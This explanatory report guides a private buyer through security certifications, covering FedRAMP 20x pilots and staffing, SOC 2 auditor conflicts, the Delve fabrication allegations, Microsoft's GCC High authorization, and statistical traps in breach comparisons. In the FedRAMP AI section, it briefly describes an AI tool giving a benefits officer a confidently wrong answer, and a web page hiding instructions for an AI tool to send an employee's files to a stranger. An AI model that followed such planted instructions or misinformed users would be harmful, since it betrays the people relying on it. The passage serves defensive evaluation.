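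Under 20x, the vendor writes a program that retrieves every account from its login system, along with the login methods each one allows. The program reports a failure if any account allows a weaker method. It might run every night and keep a record of past results. If the vendor has 250 accounts, and three belonging to contractors still accept codes sent by text message, the program would find all three the first night. An assessor who picked 25 accounts at random would have about a 27% chance of picking at least one of them.

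However, the program can check only the accounts it has access to. If the claims database has an administrator password outside the main login system, the program could report 250 successes out of 250 and miss the most dangerous account. The assessor therefore has to read the program, check what it counts as a failure, and look for systems it leaves out. Unlike reading a plan, this requires someone who understands code.

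FedRAMP says that a 20x package "always accurately reflects the service's current status", but that is true only of what the vendor's programs measure. Some important things are hard to measure this way. For example, a program can confirm that every employee finished a training course, but it can't easily check whether they would recognize a fake invoice.

### The pilots

FedRAMP opened its first pilot to almost anyone with a low-impact service. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions between May 30 and August 18, 2025. By the end of September, staff had finished reviewing only 13. FedRAMP reported 13 pilot authorizations by then, though GAO later counted 12.

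The submissions ranged from excellent to what FedRAMP called "terribly confusing". According to MeriTalk, FedRAMP director Pete Waterman said that too many were not good enough and that his office had lacked the staff to handle them. He took the blame for inviting everyone to apply.

The largest group of applicants sold compliance software. FedRAMP (2025) named one of them, Vanta, among the first four services to pass. Because 20x doesn't require a sponsor, these companies could apply even if no agency had yet wanted to pay for their review. But they also build tools for collecting audit evidence, so they probably found the process easier than a typical vendor would. Their success doesn't show how well 20x would suit a company that mainly processes claims.

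The second pilot, for moderate services, ran from November 18, 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP admitted only companies that had passed the first pilot, AI services on its priority list, and tools, such as trust centers, that would help other applicants. According to FedRAMP (2026), it received 14 qualifying submissions. It authorized the first group on March 6 and six more providers by April 27. Reviews went faster when vendors explained what each piece of evidence was for and stated clearly what would count as a failure. Assessors liked working with vendors during the process but were unsure how deeply to test. If FedRAMP doesn't settle this, assessors could be as inconsistent under 20x as providers complained they were under the old route.

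FedRAMP published its final rules in June 2026. It had hoped to open 20x for low and moderate services in January but opened it only on August 31, according to Coalfire's *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026). A government shutdown in October and November 2025 caused some of the delay.

### Four classes in place of three levels

In May 2026, FedRAMP replaced the names low, moderate and high with Classes B, C and D, and added Class A for beginners. A vendor can start Class A with a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so a report it bought for private customers can now help it enter the federal market. Yet FedRAMP found that no one in its first pilot wanted to reuse a SOC 2 assessment, perhaps because those applicants joined to try the new method.

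Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, gives the position in early November:

| Class | Nearest old label | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | 7 |
| B | Low | 12 from the pilots, none under the full rules |
| C | Moderate | About 14 from the pilots, 1 under the full rules |
| D | High | None |

The AI search company Perplexity holds the only full Class C certification, which it received on October 29. Nearly 100 other products had begun the process. Hundreds of services still hold Rev5 authorizations, so 20x remains a small part of the program. FedRAMP proposed requirements for a Class D pilot in October. In 2025 it aimed to retire the Rev5 route by the end of September 2027, starting with low and moderate services, but according to Secureframe, the final rules set transition deadlines that run into 2028.

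An agency can't tell from the class alone how FedRAMP assessed a service, because Rev5 services use the same letters. A Class C listing could mean a traditional assessment, a pilot assessment under lighter requirements, or an assessment under the full 20x rules. FedRAMP has marked pilot certifications in the Marketplace since October 21, so an agency can now tell those apart from the others.

### What priority for AI services means

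In August 2025, FedRAMP published criteria for giving AI services priority, and on September 2 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the list. The main benefit was an earlier place in line, since a listed AI company could enter the second pilot without having passed the first, while most other vendors had to wait. Listed companies still had to do the security work. Waterman said participants had to address every 20x requirement and recommendation, according to Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025).

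ChatGPT now has a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government has one in Class B. Anthropic has a product going through the process. An agency can use these certifications to judge how well a company protects the service that runs the model. For example, it can check who can open employees' stored conversations, whether the company encrypts them, and how quickly the company fixes flaws in its software.

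A FedRAMP certification doesn't show how the model behaves. An AI tool could confidently give a benefits officer the wrong answer about whether a veteran qualifies for a payment, even if its login system, encryption and backups all worked as they should. FedRAMP also doesn't certify that a model will refuse dangerous requests or treat applicants fairly. When Perplexity announced its certification, it said it was committed to giving public servants "accurate" AI, but the certification isn't evidence of accuracy.

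Behavior and security can overlap. A web page might contain hidden instructions for an AI tool to send an employee's files to a stranger. Good access controls would limit which files the tool could reach, and FedRAMP can help an agency check those controls. But an agency that wants to know how often the model follows such instructions has to test it or find someone who has.

### More authorizations from a smaller staff

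FedRAMP sped up while losing most of its staff. Its headcount fell from 80 to 28 during 2025, according to Federal News Network. Nextgov's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reports that headcount had dropped to 20 in July before GSA hired some replacements, and that the goal for the following year was 43. The budget fell from $22 million to $11 million, with $10 million planned for fiscal 2026. ProPublica attributes the reductions to the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. FedRAMP adds that temporary pandemic-era funding had run out. In March 2026, ProPublica found that roughly two dozen employees remained.

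Even so, FedRAMP completed 131 traditional authorizations in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. In the previous 13 years it had averaged about 27 a year, a little more than 350 in total. By then the final review took less than 30 days from when FedRAMP received the finished package. That doesn't include the months a vendor spends building safeguards and working with an assessor.

The record year's 131 authorizations came partly from clearing a backlog. Nearly 90 services were already waiting when the year began. If FedRAMP authorized all of them that year, only about 40 authorizations came from newer applications.

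FedRAMP credits its decision to assign almost all its staff to the backlog and a change in the purpose of the final review. Its board let reviewers focus on whether agencies had the information they needed, instead of trying to remove every risk. Under this reading, the office stopped repeating work that the assessor and the sponsoring agency had already done. Agencies got useful products sooner and lost little, because they had to judge the risk themselves anyway.

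People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the program is little more than a rubber stamp. Its 2024 authorization of Microsoft's GCC High despite reviewers' doubts strengthened that criticism. GSA replied that FedRAMP's job is to check that agencies have adequate information. Many agencies lack the staff for a thorough review, so if FedRAMP does less, the assessor's review may be the only one left. FedRAMP also canceled monitoring meetings during the cuts, according to MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled*.

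The number of authorizations doesn't show whether FedRAMP has become faster or less careful, because either change would increase it. GAO found agencies falling short on work that FedRAMP expects them to do, which gives the critics some support. But FedRAMP spent many months on the first 20x submissions and criticized their quality, which suggests that it wasn't approving them automatically. It would help to know how often reviewers now send packages back, and whether services authorized since 2025 have more serious incidents than older ones.

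The office has also found some low-effort ways to check on vendors. In July 2026, it tested whether authorized providers were reading their emergency inboxes. Those that didn't respond had until August 4 to send FedRAMP a plan for fixing the problem or lose their certification. The test can catch a vendor that has stopped paying attention, but it can't detect poor security at a vendor that responds on time.

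### What a private buyer can learn from a listing

The Marketplace is public, so the insurer can look up the claims vendor there even though the insurer isn't a federal agency. It should check whether the certification is current, which class it is in, whether it is Rev5 or 20x, and whether it came from a pilot. Since November 2026, listings have also shown which outside services a product uses and whether FedRAMP has certified them. This helps answer the question about subcontractors that a SOC 2 report can leave open.

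The insurer probably can't see the full package, which the vendor prepares for agencies, but it can ask for a summary of the assessor's findings. It should also ask which edition of the service the FedRAMP authorization covers. According to FedRAMP, nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government-focused edition. If the vendor runs its government edition on separate servers with stricter access rules, the insurer's medical records would be on the commercial edition, which the assessor may never have examined.

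## Judging whether the assessor did the work

The insurer now has a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate and a FedRAMP listing for its claims vendor. The vendor chose and paid the outside firm that assessed it for each one. A strict assessor risks losing clients to a lenient one, and the buyer would prefer the strict one but usually has no say. In the German survey discussed earlier, certified organizations gave customers' requests almost no weight when they picked a certifier.

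Suppose an accounting firm needs 100 hours for a SOC 2 examination if its staff draw their own samples and read the records, but only 15 hours if they sign what the vendor hands them. At a cost of $100 an hour, the careful firm must charge more than $10,000 to make a profit, while the careless firm can charge $6,000 and make $4,500. Both reports have the same headings and the same unqualified opinion, so a vendor whose customers can't tell the difference has little reason to pay the higher price.

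Compliance platforms can make the conflict worse. They sell software that collects audit evidence and supplies policy templates, and many also introduce the customer to an auditor. If a platform sends an audit firm 200 clients a year at $5,000 each, the firm earns $1 million a year from those referrals. Failing one client puts $5,000 at risk, but a reputation for failing the platform's clients could cost the firm all $1 million.

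Assessors can still do honest work when the client pays them. Listed companies pay their financial auditors too. GSA, the agency that runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. That defense depends on someone identifying the auditors who fail to meet those expectations.

### Who checks the assessors

A CPA who performs a SOC 2 examination has to be independent of the vendor, in fact and in appearance. The CPA can't, for example, run the vendor's access controls and then give an opinion on them. The CPA must also choose the tests and reach the conclusions, rather than leave either to the vendor or its software supplier. State boards license CPA firms and can discipline those that break the rules.

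The main routine check is peer review. About every three years, another CPA firm reviews the auditor's quality management and reads a selection of its finished work. The result is pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail. A new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrolls in the program, so a firm that issues 20 reports a month could issue 360 before a peer reviewer reads any of them.

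The reviewed firm also normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as an assessor paid by the company it assesses. Congress ended that arrangement for firms that audit listed companies in 2002, when it created a public board to inspect them, but the board doesn't inspect SOC 2 work.

For ISO 27001, an accreditation body examines the certifier's files and watches some of its auditors at work. The international standard for these certifiers also bars them from selling advice on the management systems they certify. But an unaccredited certifier can issue a certificate that looks much the same. FedRAMP can discipline an assessor directly by putting it on a "corrective action plan", which may end with the assessor losing its accreditation.

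Lawsuits are a weaker safeguard for a private buyer. The insurer has no contract with the vendor's auditor, SOC 2 reports restrict who may rely on them, and US states differ on when someone other than the client can sue an accountant. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if a certification is flawed, the companies that relied on it may bear the liability. The insurer has a better claim against the vendor if their contract makes the vendor responsible for the accuracy of the information it provides.

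### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded the compliance platform Delve in 2023. It promised to get companies through SOC 2 in days and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, an anonymous former client writing as DeepDelver accused the company, in *Delve* (2026), of supplying fake evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for them. Delve and its founders deny this.

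According to the former client, Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000, then lowered the price to $13,000 during the sales call. When the client mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had paid for the penetration test, the rate would have been $30 an hour. DeepDelver writes that the client received only a vulnerability scan, in which software looks for known flaws.

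According to the same account, the platform contained finished minutes for board meetings that never happened and a risk assessment that listed the same ten risks for every customer. The client could accept each risk with a click. The client's public security page was ready before the client had done any work, and it described data-recovery exercises that never took place. When some employees missed their training and laptop checks, Delve allegedly marked the tasks as complete.

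DeepDelver admits that the company accepted all this and kept quiet when its own customers received false answers about its security. Such a client has a motive to blame its supplier, but the admission also damages the client, which makes this part of the story somewhat more believable.

The wider claims are based on a leak. In December 2025, several hundred Delve customers were told by email that anyone could open a company spreadsheet with links to their audit reports. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but said the customers' final reports were still valid.

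DeepDelver and other former clients searched 575 leaked files and counted 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a blog post by the whistleblowing software vendor WeMoral, states that 493 of the 494 were nearly identical, but 493 is the number of files that contained one particular stock sentence. Some of the other repeated text is harder to explain.

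| Repeated text | Files containing it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence about security software on employees' devices | 493 of 494 SOC 2 drafts | Vendors started from the same template |
| A sentence about security policies with the same grammatical mistake | 492 of 494 SOC 2 drafts | The template contained the mistake |
| A finding that key people and roles had not changed | 259 of 259 Type 2 drafts | Placeholder text that the auditor would replace |
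| A finding that no security incidents occurred, with the same missing word | 259 of 259 Type 2 drafts | Placeholder text that the auditor would replace |

The finding about key people is the most informative, because startups change managers often. If each company had only a 5% chance of changing a key person during its test period, the chance that none of the 259 did so would be 0.95 to the 259th power, or about 1 in 590,000. The finding is therefore almost certainly not true of all 259 companies. It could still be harmless if the auditors replaced it after doing their tests.

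In its response to the allegations, Delve says it doesn't issue compliance reports. It says that it gives auditors access to the evidence, that customers edit a draft, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve's defense depends on that independent testing, but DeepDelver alleges that the auditors simply signed. Some drafts reportedly contained test results and a final opinion before the customer had supplied a description of its system.

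It is normal for auditors to prepare some of the wording in advance. They can write "we inspected the list of departures" before opening the list, but they can't know that all the accounts were closed on time until they check. The final reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether anyone did the tests. Leaked drafts alone can't show that, but they do show that customers were looking at conclusions nobody had yet done the work to support.

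In a later statement, Delve accused the posts of using fabricated claims and selected screenshots, and of ignoring more than 600 automated tests. It added that every compliance platform uses policy templates. That is a fair answer about policies, since a company can adopt a standard rule and then follow it. But it doesn't answer the complaint about board minutes, which are false if the meeting they record never took place.

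In a video on April 3, 2026, Delve's founders called the reports a "targeted cyberattack" and a smear campaign. Y Combinator, the startup program that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". According to WeMoral, the founders also offered customers free new audits and promised a new network of auditors.

### The lawsuits that followed

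A class action in Texas shows how a disputed report can matter to people who never saw it. In March 2026, attackers stole the credentials used to publish LiteLLM, a popular library that connects programs to AI models, and released two malicious versions. One victim was Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce training data for AI labs. The attackers claimed to have taken about four terabytes of its data, including identity documents and recorded interviews.

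LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 report and ISO 27001 certificate through Delve. The plaintiffs therefore named Delve as a defendant alongside Mercor and LiteLLM's owner in a complaint filed on April 5, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. They allege that Delve fabricated at least 494 reports, matching the number of SOC 2 drafts in the leak. Mercor was not a Delve customer. After the breach, LiteLLM dropped Delve and said it would get certified again through Vanta, a competing platform.

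The plaintiffs would have to connect a weak audit to the theft, which may be difficult. A careful auditor might have asked how LiteLLM protected its publishing credentials and prompted it to fix a weakness, but might also have tested 25 other things and missed the weakness.

It's less clear whether a California case also names Delve. WeMoral reports that a complaint filed there on April 21 does. But Hausfeld, a law firm that sued Mercor and others in the same court that day, doesn't mention Delve on its page *Mercor Data Breach*.

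The claims in the Texas complaint were unproven when ComplianceHub.Wiki described it in April, and no court had found any defendant liable. A buyer who needs the case's status as of December 2026 should look up 6:26-CV-00143-H on the federal courts' docket system, because a judge may have dismissed, moved or narrowed the case since April.

### How the AICPA responded

The AICPA was already worried about quick SOC 2 work before DeepDelver's first post. Its magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, ran an article in February 2026 warning that promises of "fast and easy" reports threatened the reports' credibility. In May, the AICPA told peer reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file was often not enough to find the problem.

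Reviewers now have to ask how a firm uses outside platforms and whether it finishes its work in a plausible time. If the answers suggest a higher risk, a reviewer may pick several examinations, often about five, from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes or tests suggest that the auditor didn't adapt the work to each client.

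Comparing files can reveal copying that no single file would show. A report with 25 clean tests of departing employees looks normal until four other companies' reports turn out to have the same tests and the same oddly worded result. If half of a large firm's reports contain copied tests, five reports chosen at random would include at least two with copied tests about 81% of the time. If only a tenth do, the chance falls to 8%, so a firm that copies tests for a minority of its clients could still go undetected.

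If the reviewer concludes that the work didn't follow professional standards, the firm is more likely to receive a deficiency in its peer review. It may then have to change its quality procedures or pay an outsider to check finished examinations. Customers who relied on the earlier reports might never hear about the problem.

The AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of scheduled reviews on June 1, 2026, to help them choose which files to read. In some cases, an expert checks the reviewer's conclusions, which partly addresses the problem of firms paying their reviewers. Reviews happen every three years, so the new approach won't reach every established firm until about 2029. A buyer comparing reports today can't assume that a past review included it.

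### Microsoft's GCC High

FedRAMP adds a government review after the paid assessor has finished, which can catch what a lenient assessor misses. FedRAMP staff found serious gaps in Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) and authorized the product anyway. ProPublica reconstructed the case in March 2026 from internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

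GCC High is a group of cloud services, including email and Teams, for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved it for its own use in early 2020, after an outside assessor and the department's staff evaluated it. FedRAMP received the file that April. Agencies could use the product during the review, and the FedRAMP Marketplace listed it as "in process". Other agencies and defense contractors such as Boeing began using it.

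The reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data moved through each service and where the system encrypted it. An email, for example, may pass through a spam filter and a backup on its way to an inbox. If the system has to decrypt the message at one of those stops, anyone who controls that server may be able to read it. A reviewer can't identify those stops from a general promise to use encryption.

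Microsoft said it would be too hard to draw diagrams for every service, so FedRAMP asked it to start with the email service, Exchange Online. After several months, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption and decryption took place. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but former reviewers said the diagrams never became detailed enough, and the process never moved on to other services.

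In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, told Microsoft that the review was over and that the company would have to start again. Over three and a half years, his staff had held 18 technical sessions and spent 480 hours on the review, equal to 12 weeks of full-time work for one person. Microsoft's slow answers caused much of the delay, but FedRAMP's effort was also small for a product that much of the government was adopting.

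Coalfire was GCC High's first assessor, and Kratos later replaced it. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share privately any concerns they wouldn't put in official reports. That helped FedRAMP's reviewers, but an agency that read only the official assessment wouldn't have known about the concerns.

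By the end of 2023, the Justice Department had used the product for more than three years and leaving would have been expensive, so it had a strong interest in the outcome. At a meeting that December, its chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft and criticized FedRAMP's work. Microsoft hired her in 2025. The company says there was "absolutely no connection" between the job and her decisions, and that she stands by her department's evaluation.

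FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team. They examined only two services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for flaws and how quickly it fixed them. The team wrote that it lacked confidence in assessing the system's overall security. It still recommended authorization with conditions, because a refusal would affect the many agencies that already used GCC High.

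FedRAMP authorized the product on December 26, 2024, almost five years after receiving the file. In an attached cover report, it listed the deficiencies, noted that some risks were unknown, and told agencies to take their questions to Microsoft.

The order of events made a refusal much harder. As an illustration, suppose a reviewer expects a flaw to cost agencies $20 million over several years. Before anyone uses the product, switching to another one might cost $5 million, so the reviewer should reject it. Once the agencies depend on it, switching might cost $50 million, and approval becomes the cheaper choice. A slow review therefore also benefits the vendor, because it gives the product time to become indispensable.

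### What the companies and the government reply

Microsoft says it gave FedRAMP comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible, and has met the conditions of the authorization. John Bergin, who represented Microsoft in the review, told ProPublica that the company's drawings fell short because no standard existed for them. FedRAMP's template weakens that explanation. The reviewers also said Amazon and Google routinely provided this level of detail, though both had built their cloud systems from scratch, while Microsoft had to map decades-old code.

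Kratos stands by its assessment and denies that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet. It says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP's rules required, and that its own talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan because it thought the firm should have pushed Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed but gave some assessors more training. Coalfire declined to answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft says it knows of no private warnings.

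Only one reviewer, who is anonymous, described those warnings, so the account is weaker evidence than the written findings. GSA wouldn't discuss the private channel, but said that an assessor that finds a problem should record it as a formal finding, which gives the provider a chance to fix it. Later agencies could then read the finding too. However, an assessor that puts an embarrassing finding in writing is more likely to lose the client.

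### Whether FedRAMP judges security

At the December 2023 meeting, Bergin argued that the assessor and the Justice Department had already reviewed GCC High, so FedRAMP should essentially accept their work. He later told ProPublica that judging security was the assessors' job. He said that if FedRAMP distrusted Kratos, it should have raised that with the firm, since FedRAMP decides which firms may assess.

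A provider that has paid an approved assessor can reasonably say it's unfair when the government doesn't trust the result, but a second reviewer who has to accept the assessor's findings can't catch the assessor's mistakes.

The White House's July 2024 memo on FedRAMP supports the stricter view by requiring an expert program that can "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud providers, including their encryption. GSA has since told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the memo, thinks the public expects more.

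The two positions are partly compatible. An agency can decide how much risk to accept while FedRAMP checks whether the provider's claims are true, but it can't decide well if the encryption doesn't work as the provider described.

Even by GSA's narrower test, the decision on GCC High is hard to defend. GSA says FedRAMP exists to provide information, and the second team found that the missing documentation impaired agencies' ability to make informed decisions about risk. The best argument for the decision is that agencies could see in the cover report what was missing, and that an authorization with conditions gave the government more influence than a refusal it couldn't enforce. GSA didn't answer ProPublica's questions about the case.

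One of the unknowns came to light in 2025, when Justice Department officials learned from ProPublica that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain its government cloud, including GCC High. The department bars non-US citizens from such work unless it grants a waiver. Microsoft acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department didn't mention the engineers, but says it had told officials about them before 2020. Microsoft has since stopped using engineers in China on government systems.

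### When a vendor misleads its assessor

A careful assessor can also be given false evidence. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of the consulting firm Accenture. Prosecutors allege that she misled agencies about the security of the company's cloud platform and its compliance with FedRAMP's standards. They also allege that she hid problems from the outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal the system's true state during demonstrations.

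As of March 2026, she had pleaded not guilty and the charges were unproven. The government has not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

If the allegations are true, a stricter assessor would have helped only by collecting evidence that she didn't control. In a demonstration, the vendor decides what appears on the screen. Deception is harder when the assessor draws login records directly from the system or chooses without notice which accounts to inspect. Criminal penalties may also deter individuals in a way that losing an audit client doesn't. The Justice Department had already announced in 2021 that it would use the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, to pursue contractors that knowingly misrepresent their security.

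### Checks a buyer can make

The insurer can check much of this remotely, starting with the name on the SOC 2 opinion. A CPA firm needs a state license, which the insurer can look up through the state's board of accountancy or CPAverify, a free national database. It should search for the firm as well as the partner. Staff in another country can do some of the testing, but the licensed firm has to supervise them and take responsibility for the opinion.

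The insurer should then ask for the firm's latest peer review report. The AICPA publishes results for many firms, and others can send a copy. The insurer should check the rating and confirm that the reviewer looked at an "examination of a service organization", the category that includes SOC 2. A firm with excellent reviews of its pension-plan audits may have little experience of cloud security. If the firm is too new to have been reviewed, the insurer can ask when its first review is due and where its partners learned the work.

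The dates may also reveal a problem. Suppose the vendor's test period ran from April 1 to June 30, it bought its compliance platform on May 4, and the auditor signed on July 3. Controls that rely on the platform can't have worked in April, and the auditor had three days after the period ended to finish the tests and have a colleague review them. Either fact may have an innocent explanation, such as an older manual process or testing during the period, but the vendor should be able to give it.

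The assessor's fee is also worth asking about, although the vendor may not disclose it. At $150 an hour, a $6,000 fee pays for 40 hours, or half an hour for each of 80 controls, with no time left to plan the work or write the report. Software can speed up evidence collection, but someone still has to judge the evidence.

Next, the insurer can look for text that could only be about this vendor. Much of the auditor's letter follows standard wording, so its similarity to other letters means very little. The system description and test results should be more specific to the vendor. If the auditor found no changes in key roles, but the vendor announced a new head of engineering in May, the result is wrong. A large buyer can also compare the same audit firm's reports on different suppliers, as the peer reviewers do.

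Finally, the insurer can question the auditor. The auditor will need the vendor's permission to discuss the work, so the insurer should ask the vendor for it before signing the contract. The insurer should first confirm that the auditor's firm issued this exact report, since anyone can edit a file. It can then ask who chose the samples, whether the complete lists they were drawn from came straight from the vendor's systems, and who drafted the test results. It should also ask what share of the firm's SOC 2 clients came from the vendor's compliance platform.

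The GCC High case suggests also asking the assessor whether they requested anything they didn't get. An auditor who had trouble may hesitate to volunteer it, but would take a greater risk by answering a direct question falsely. The same question works for a FedRAMP assessor or an ISO 27001 certifier.

If the vendor refuses permission, the insurer can ask for a few of the underlying records, such as the penetration test report and proof of when one former employee's account was closed. Chio, who runs the compliance company Coverbase, writes that buyers tend to relax and move on once they have a SOC 2 report. DeepDelver found that many did, but some asked for the records behind it. The company selling to them couldn't produce the records in time and lost several of those deals.

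## Judging whether a passed audit means better security

Even if these checks satisfy the insurer that every assessor did honest work, it still doesn't know whether vendors that pass audits suffer fewer breaches than other vendors, or whether the audits are the reason. To choose between two vendors, it only needs to know that certified vendors tend to be safer. But requiring its current vendor to get certified helps only if certification itself improves security.

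### How a simple comparison misleads

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 firms, 1,000 are careful and 1,000 are careless. Each year, 2% of the careful firms and 6% of the careless ones suffer a breach, and certification doesn't change how any of them protect data. If 60% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones get certified, the certified group contains 600 careful firms with 12 breaches and 200 careless firms with another 12. That is 24 breaches among 800 firms, or 3.0%, compared with 4.7% for uncertified firms. The certified firms' breach rate is more than a third lower, even though certification prevented no breaches. If 20% of the careful firms and 60% of the careless ones were certified instead, the certified firms would have the higher breach rate.

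| Who gets certified | Breaches among 800 certified firms | Breaches among 1,200 uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of careful firms, 20% of careless firms | 24 (3.0%) | 56 (4.7%) |
| 20% of careful firms, 60% of careless firms | 40 (5.0%) | 40 (3.3%) |

The same problem can hide a benefit. Suppose mostly careless firms get certified, but certification now prevents a third of the certified firms' breaches. Their 40 breaches fall to about 27, a rate of 3.3%, which is the same as for the uncertified firms. A researcher comparing the two groups would find no difference and might wrongly conclude that certification was useless.

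Real firms differ in ways that could bias the comparison in either direction. Certification costs careful firms less, as in the earlier signaling example. But firms that hold a lot of customer data have more reason to get audited, and thieves have more reason to attack them. Schoenfeld's *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits* found that 29% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 had SOC audits. Companies that managed data for corporate customers were more likely to have one.

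An uncertified firm may also be careful but unable to afford certification. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), an interview study of small Danish companies, several participants called price one of the main obstacles to certification. One company had finished an ISO 27001 project and met the requirements without getting certified.

Timing matters too, because a firm may seek a certificate after a breach frightens its managers or customers. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) studies how firms change their security products after an attack. If attacks also lead firms to get certified, a researcher who ignores when each breach and certification happened will count earlier breaches against the certificate.

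Finally, researchers can count only the breaches that become known. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) cites industry estimates that the true number is 3 to 30 times higher. Suppose certified firms keep better logs and disclose one breach in three, while uncertified firms disclose one in ten. The rates of 3.0% and 4.7% would then appear as 1.0% and 0.5%, and certified firms would seem to be breached twice as often.

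### Breached companies with and without certificates

The certification company PECB reviewed large data breaches in a white paper and stressed that none of the breached companies was certified to ISO 27001 at the time. It concluded that companies should get certified to reduce or eliminate breaches. PECB sells ISO 27001 training and certification, so it can profit when companies follow this advice.

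Readers can't draw conclusions from such a list without knowing how many similar companies were certified. If 5% of similar companies held a certificate and certification had no effect, the chance that none of ten listed companies held one would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Certificates were rare at the time, since PECB's own figures imply fewer than 24,000 worldwide in 2014.

Some of the breached companies had adopted the standard's requirements without an outside audit. PECB treats these cases as an argument for certification, because nobody had checked how well the companies complied. The cases could equally be a sign that the requirements don't prevent large breaches.

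Despite being ISO 27001 certified, Equifax, the US credit bureau, had a breach in 2017 that exposed the personal data of more than 147 million people, according to *The Role of Employees’ Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance* (Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev, 2025). Employees had failed to fix a known software flaw, though the standard requires organizations to watch for such flaws and act on them. Subsidiaries had relied on the certificate instead of doing proper security reviews of their own.

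The Equifax case shows that a certified company can have a large breach. But like PECB's list, it can't show how often certified companies have such breaches compared with others.

### Website seals that attracted the wrong sites

The best-known evidence that certification can attract untrustworthy companies comes from privacy seals on websites. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared about half a million popular sites with and without seals from TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. Economists use "adverse selection" to mean that an offer appeals most to the people it suits least, such as insurance that mainly attracts bad drivers.

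Edelman measured how the sites actually behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
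|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine Privacy | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and for whether a site was a .com or a .org. He also considered that certified sites might be more complex, with more ways to fail an automated test. When he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the certified ones still did worse.

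TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own answers, and Edelman counted 3,416 complaints since January 2003, none of which had led TRUSTe to require any change from a member. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory complaint record. Its better result may be luck, since a group of 287 average sites would include three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time. Its stricter process also limited its growth. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later closed the program to new ones.

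TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of Edelman's study that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's result. If untrustworthy sites are the most eager to get a seal, TRUSTe could improve every site it certified and the certified group could still be less trustworthy than average.

TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy. It said that one of the four sites Edelman had singled out was on its member list only because of a database error, and that two others had left the program. Edelman (2006) accepted that those two no longer held certifications. But errors would have to be common to explain the whole gap. If certified sites were untrustworthy at the same rate as uncertified ones, about 23 of the 924 would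 be untrustworthy, so 27 of the 50 rated that way would have to be mistakes, with no similar mistakes among the uncertified sites.

The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. Edelman classed 1.8% of TRUSTe's January 2000 members as untrustworthy and 3.4% of its January 2006 members, though he had to assume that sites' past behavior matched their current behavior. Respectable early members can give a seal a good reputation that later applicants exploit.

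The same could happen to SOC 2 if cheap reports attract vendors with something to hide. But a privacy seal based on self-assessment is a poor comparison for a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant tests records. Edelman's result applies best to documents that anyone can get with little checking, like the $6,000 report described earlier.

### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

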